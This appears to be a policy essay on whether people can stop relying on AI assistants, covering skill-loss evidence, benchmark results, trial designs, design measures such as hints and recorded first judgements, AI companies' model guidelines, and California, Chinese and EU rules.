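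In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support people's control over their own lives. Two of the six bear on reliance: encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries by declining to become a user's partner or professional adviser. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 requests and another graded each model's single reply to every request, deducting points from 10. A model asked for help with learning loses 7 points for giving the final answer. The models averaged 33.5% for encouraging learning and 33.0% for keeping social boundaries.

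The learning requests come from imaginary students who ask for guidance and say they don't want the answer, but the most common message from the real students in Turkey was a request for the answer. A model could score perfectly with the imaginary students and still give answers to real students who ask for them, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would treat the users most at risk.

A model's behaviour can change quickly. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, and the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12% and 24%. The main advantage of scoring replies is that a tester can spot a change like that in an afternoon. But neither OpenAI's tests nor HumanAgencyBench measures the people who use the chatbot. A chatbot could pass every test and end every conversation by suggesting that the nurse ring her sister, and she could still rely on the chatbot when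 she needs someone to talk to at four in the morning.

Researchers could check whether good scores for replies lead to better outcomes for people. They could randomly assign students to six models whose scores for encouraging learning differ widely, then run a withdrawal test on each group. If the students with the low-scoring models ended up furthest behind, companies could use the quick test with more confidence. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest similar randomised trials in education and say that effects over several sessions should be a priority. They also ask developers not to treat the scores as targets.

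### Running the test on real people

OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart, in July and September 2026. At the rate Krakauer estimates, a mental skill that someone stops using would go through only about 55% of its eventual decline in that time. By the end of a year-long trial of one model, hardly anyone would still be using that model.

Researchers could keep the same model running throughout a trial, but participants would hear about better ones and some would secretly switch. Comparing ways of using AI, such as asking for finished work or for hints, probably makes more sense. Skill loss depends on which parts of a job people stop doing, and a result about that should still apply when models change, though better models will tempt people to hand over more.

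Taking AI away can also do harm. A hospital can't fairly ask patients to accept a higher chance of a missed cancer so that researchers can measure how much skill their doctors have lost. Doctors could instead read recorded scans, or commit to a judgement on each new case before seeing the AI's, as the chess players did. With the second method, the patient still gets the AI's help, but a doctor who knows that help is coming may look less carefully, so her first judgement could understate what she can do alone.

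There may be no safe way to test distressed users by taking their chatbot away. Researchers should not randomly assign someone to lose a chatbot that she says stops her from killing herself. They can instead study such people when companies change their chatbots anyway, or let them cut down gradually and return whenever they like. With either method, the people whose reliance is most entrenched are likely to be missing from the best experiments.

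People who stop by choice are a poor substitute for people randomly assigned to stop, because many of them stopped when they did because they had good friends or were still in practice. Dropouts can cause the same problem in a randomised trial. Suppose 100 of the translators with the 15-point shortfall have to stop using AI. Sixty last the six weeks and return to 72, while forty give up and stay at 57. If the researchers count only the sixty, they will find no shortfall, but the average for all 100 is 66, which is still 6 points short.

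A product can also pass a short test and entrench reliance later. If an assistant will eventually reduce its users' skill by 15 points, and they lose the skill at Krakauer's rate, they will be less than 3 points down after two weeks and more than 10 points down after twelve. This assumes they use it equally throughout. Someone caught in the loop would start with an occasional paragraph and hand over whole documents months later, so even less of the loss would appear in the first two weeks.

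Researchers could enrol a large group of new users and randomly assign each person a time to be asked to stop: after one, three, six or twelve months. If people who stop after a month recover in a week, but people who stop after a year need three months, reliance becomes harder to reverse with longer use. The first results would arrive within weeks of the first group stopping, and later groups would show whether those results hold after longer use.

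## Reversibility as a requirement in product design, company policy and law

A trial with staggered stopping dates would take more than a year, but product teams are deciding now whether an assistant should give a student the answer or a hint. If they treated reversibility as a requirement, they would have to ask before release whether someone who had used the product for a year could still stop. They have several ways to make that more likely, but the evidence for them is thin. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* recommends some of them but concedes that nobody has yet shown that any design prevents long-term skill loss.

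### Keeping people in practice

Some measures address the first condition for self-entrenching reliance, that use weakens the fallback, by leaving part of the work to the person. An assistant can give hints before answers, as the tutor in the Turkish trial did. Students who practised with that tutor did about as well in the exam as those without AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard tried a much simpler version. They added a short instruction to DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, telling it to reply with questions instead of long answers. When they requested a recipe, the reply contained questions that a user might have to check the fridge to answer. Many people would find this annoying when they want to cook. The test covered three such examples and no real users, so it showed only that a developer can easily produce this behaviour.

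A stricter design makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *The Silent Cost* gives the example of a doctor who records a provisional diagnosis and then sees where the AI agrees and disagrees. She practises on every case, and the hospital gets a running record of her unaided judgement, which would show a decline early. The paper cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which designs of this kind made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, though participants found them more effort and liked them less. The study measured over-reliance during a session, so it doesn't show whether these designs preserve skill over a year.

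Buijsman and colleagues prefer to give the person and the AI separate jobs, because someone whose main job is to correct an AI seldom gets to use her own skill. They cite a Swedish breast screening study that replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI. The radiologist and the AI read each scan independently, and either could send the woman for more tests. The screening caught more cancers, and the radiologist practised on whole scans without seeing any AI marks. However, each scan then needs only one human reader, so a clinic that screens the same number of women has to either give its radiologists half as much practice or employ half as many.

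Scheduled work without AI also addresses the first condition. Like compulsory manual flying, it interrupts the loop in which weaker skills lead to more use of automation. Buijsman and colleagues recommend similar training for people who share high-risk tasks with AI, but knew of no results on whether it helps them cope with failures that the AI does not signal.

When the alternative to an AI is other people, preserving that alternative requires staying in touch with them. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise when someone is treating it as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with people offline. But users may soon ignore a suggestion that appears every night. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI also announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

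### Slower loss and faster relearning

Measures that slow the loss of a skill and measures that speed up relearning can look equally good at first. Suppose an employee scores 70 without AI, and a year of using it lowers her unaided score to 55, where it levels off. After she stops using the AI, she regains 2.5 points a month. Her firm can buy an assistant that gives hints, which halves the rate of decline, or pay for a retraining course that doubles the rate of recovery.

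| | Assistant that gives hints | Retraining course |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone after one year | 62.5 | 55 |
| Time to get back to 70 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Score alone after two years | 55 | 55 |
| Time to get back to 70 | 6 months | 3 months |

The hints are the better choice if the AI fails without warning after a year, because the employee can do better work that same day, but the course is better if the firm decides to drop the AI after two years. In Lambiotte's model of a whole population, the speed of relearning similarly determines whether people who have lost the skill ever go back to using it. The hints would do better than this if they also made the employee's skill stop declining at a higher level.

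Help with relearning addresses the fourth condition, that recovery is slower or more burdensome than people will tolerate. *The Silent Cost* proposes a "recovery mechanism" in which the user stops the AI's output, has a quiet period to think, and then resumes control of the decision. The quiet period may well help someone overloaded by an afternoon of AI summaries, but, as the paper acknowledges, it won't restore a skill that has faded over three years. That requires practice. Graded exercises and an AI tutor would probably help more, although most trials of AI tutors have taught people new skills rather than restored lost ones.

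Gradual reduction also makes recovery easier to bear, since someone who couldn't cope with a bad month may be able to cope with one bad day. The best evidence on stopping comes from people who stopped all at once. The Americans who gave up AI for two weeks managed without tapering, but they had used it mostly for practical questions, and a heavy user of a companion app may need to go more slowly. Chalkidis and Søgaard favour enforced quotas because they think addicted users would probably ignore prompts to take a break, as smokers ignore the warnings on cigarette packets. However, a quota alone doesn't help users practise doing things without AI or find other company.

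Letting people export their preferences and old conversations mainly helps them switch to another assistant. European data-protection law already gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided, but someone who wants to manage without any assistant needs a record of how to do the work. The Finnish accountants kept part of such a record by copying their old software's report forms into spreadsheets. A coding assistant might help a programmer in the same way by keeping plain notes on why it built a program as it did.

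### What AI companies ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its general-access models, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude should simply provide it. Claude should respond differently if the user has said she wants to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it and also encourage her to have other sources of support.

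This rule is sensible for one conversation, but skills fade over thousands of them. The driver with the spare navigation unit would have endorsed the directions on every trip. It also matters when she reflects. On the day she bought the unit, she might have objected to losing her knowledge of the streets. Eight years later, she may approve of relying on the unit because she can't imagine driving without it. *The Silent Cost* calls an extreme version of this "preference inversion", in which a person prefers to delegate a task, can no longer do it alone, and denies or plays down the loss. All three conditions must hold, so someone who knows what she has given up and still wants the tool is making an ordinary choice. An assistant could avoid part of the problem by asking new users which abilities they want to keep and reminding them of their answer later.

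OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Taken at face value, it covers people's ability to stop relying on AI better than Anthropic's wording does, because it applies even to users who haven't asked to learn anything.

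In practice it may change less than that suggests. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a set of defaults, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that users can explicitly override user-level principles. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it mustn't treat its guess about what she will later think as a decision she has already made. If a student demands the answer, the model will presumably give a reason to try the problem first, and then give the answer.

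OpenAI has also set limits on how its models may keep people using them. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes a staff member announcing a section in an earlier version of the Spec, "Respect real-world ties", which told models to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. These commitments matter for companion chatbots, but they would not have helped the Finnish accountants, whose software wasn't designed to keep their attention.

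Models also fall short of these documents. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated users. Across all the areas tested, the models did what experts considered desirable 69% of the time and avoided what experts considered undesirable 53% of the time. For learning and skill development the figures were 46% and 16%, the lowest of any area, while emotional support was one of the models' common strengths. The exact figures are rough because another model did the scoring, and most human experts agreed with it in 83% of the cases they reviewed. Still, the gap between the two areas is large enough to suggest that developers have worked much harder on supporting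 distressed users than on helping users keep their job skills.

### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that restriction.

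The Californian law therefore requires disclosure and warnings. These would do little for the nurse who confides in a chatbot, because she knows that it's an AI, she is an adult, and she talks to it for ten minutes at a time. Even a sixteen-year-old with the same habit would never see the three-hour reminder.

China has gone further, with interim measures on human-like interactive AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies announced in 2026. As Chalkidis and Søgaard describe them, the measures include assessments of mental risk, time limits and reminders that the companion isn't real. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 also told providers not to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal, and not to obstruct users who want to leave. The ban on obstruction would address the guilt-inducing goodbyes found on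 companion apps. The ban on designing to replace social contact comes closer than anything in the Californian law to protecting the friendships a user could fall back on. But a regulator would have trouble proving what a company's design goal was, and neither ban would help someone who is losing a skill at work.

The EU AI Act deals mainly with work and public services. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. This protects the ability to switch the system off, which a warning doesn't do, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can do the work without the system.

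*The Silent Cost* criticises the act for requiring a human overseer without specifying how competent she must be. The criticism is a little unfair, because Article 26 tells organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the act sets no test of unaided performance and no date for repeating one. The overseer whose catch rate fell from 80% to 40% was competent when she got the job, and these articles would not have required her employer to test her again.

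The paper suggests three additions. Developers of high-risk systems would document how a person could take the work back, and organisations using those systems would track their operators' ability over time. After an accident, investigators would ask whether the operator had been in a position to take control before they blamed her. Otherwise she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a system she couldn't control. Tracking operators' ability is probably the most useful of the three, since it would produce measurements that nobody currently has.

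Organizations such as hospitals and banks may also have to comply with these duties later than first planned. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable applied most of the high-risk rules from August 2026. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed pausing many provisions and easing the duty to ensure that staff understand AI.

Ordinary assistants and companion chatbots mostly fall outside the act's high-risk list. The act bans some manipulative techniques, but Chalkidis and Søgaard think the ban wouldn't cover addiction, because nobody intends to cause it. That reading may be too narrow, since the ban also covers techniques that distort behavior without being intended to. Still, an assistant that is honest and works well isn't manipulating its users, even if it weakens their skills.

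### The case against a requirement

An adult who asks an AI for a finished letter and gets three questions about her goals has good reason to be irritated. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, observe that measures to protect people often conflict with measures to respect their autonomy, and ask designers to justify the trade-off they choose. Anthropic tells its model that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and lists paternalism and moralising as things people find disrespectful.

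One reply to this objection is that a product can keep an option open without making anyone take it, just as building codes require stairs as well as lifts without making anyone climb them. But skills, unlike stairs, fade when nobody uses them, so keeping this option open takes regular effort from somebody. The objection is therefore strong against compulsory hints for adults. It is much weaker against measuring people's unaided performance and telling them the result. It also doesn't apply in the same way to schools, which already decide when children may use a calculator.

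Practice without AI can also harm third parties. At the detection rates in the trial of nearly 106,000 Swedish women, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year and switches the AI off for a tenth of them would miss one or two more cancers a year. It would be hard to justify this to the women affected as a way to keep their doctors in practice. Having radiologists record a reading before they see the AI's is better, because patients still benefit from the AI and the clinic loses only some of the time that the AI saves.

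Companies have a commercial reason to resist designing assistants that people can easily stop relying on. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no clear incentive for companies to make assistants more demanding, and encouraging people to disengage reduces traffic directly. If one company's assistant gives hints, its users can open a rival's app and get the answer. A common rule would therefore work better than voluntary promises, because it would bind the rival too. The commercial problem also suggests that employers could do more than consumers. A hospital group buying software for 500 radiologists can require in the contract that the software record the doctor's own reading first, and the supplier then earns money by providing that feature.

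Some skills are also not worth keeping up. A firm that made its staff practise longhand division every quarter would be wasting their time. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish learning a skill from keeping it up. Children learn mental arithmetic because it gives them a feel for numbers, and it does little harm if they later get slower at it. On this view, a programmer should learn to code without an assistant even if she later writes little code herself, because she will need to understand how programs work to diagnose them.

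The hardest practical objection is that somebody has to decide which skills to keep, and they may choose badly, as the US Naval Academy did with celestial navigation. A committee asked to list an accountant's essential skills would probably list whatever its members had learned. Starting from failures seems more promising. An employer can list the ways its AI might stop working or go wrong, then ask who would notice each one and who would carry on with the work. If the answer is nobody, the employer has found a skill to protect. This method will still miss failures that no one thought of.

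### Limiting where it applies

The simplest compromise is to require reversibility only where failure would do serious harm, which would cover air traffic control but not writing birthday poems. This fits the earlier calculation, in which, if substandard work was useless, practice was worthwhile even at a much lower chance of losing the tool. Regulators could attach the requirement to the EU's existing list of high-risk systems. But that list classifies systems by what they decide, and it doesn't include companionship, where someone can lose a great deal even if no single conversation is dangerous.

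Another compromise is to let users choose. A translator might set her assistant to give only hints on Fridays. The timing of the choice matters because the Turkish students asked for answers with an exam an hour away, and she may well do the same at five o'clock with a client waiting. The software could let her change the setting at any time but apply the change from the next day. This is hard to call paternalistic, because it holds her to her own plan. But people who never think about the setting would get no protection, and they may need it most.

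Institutions can also preserve the ability to work without AI so that each individual doesn't have to. The benefits office doesn't need all 200 of its caseworkers to stay able to decide claims by hand. If each experienced caseworker trains two colleagues a year, the office would need to keep about 22 people in practice if it could tolerate two years of disruption, or about 67 if it could tolerate only one. The managers can decide how long the public could wait and choose the size of the group accordingly. They would need to rotate claims through the group, because even designated experts will lose the skill if they don't use it.

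An institution can also make it hard to stop relying on AI even when its staff keep all their skills. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient may be addicted to opioids. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. A doctor may therefore be afraid to ignore the system even when she knows it has counted painkillers bought for a patient's dog. A reversibility requirement that tested only doctors' skills would miss this problem, so it would also need to cover what happens to people who go against the AI and turn out to be right.

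Institutional fallbacks protect the public better than they protect the worker. The benefits office can carry on if 22 people remember how to decide a claim, but the other 178 have lost a skill they might have taken to another job. Relationships are even harder for an institution to preserve. The nurse's hospital can't keep up with her sister for her, though it could arrange breaks so that she has colleagues to talk to at four in the morning.
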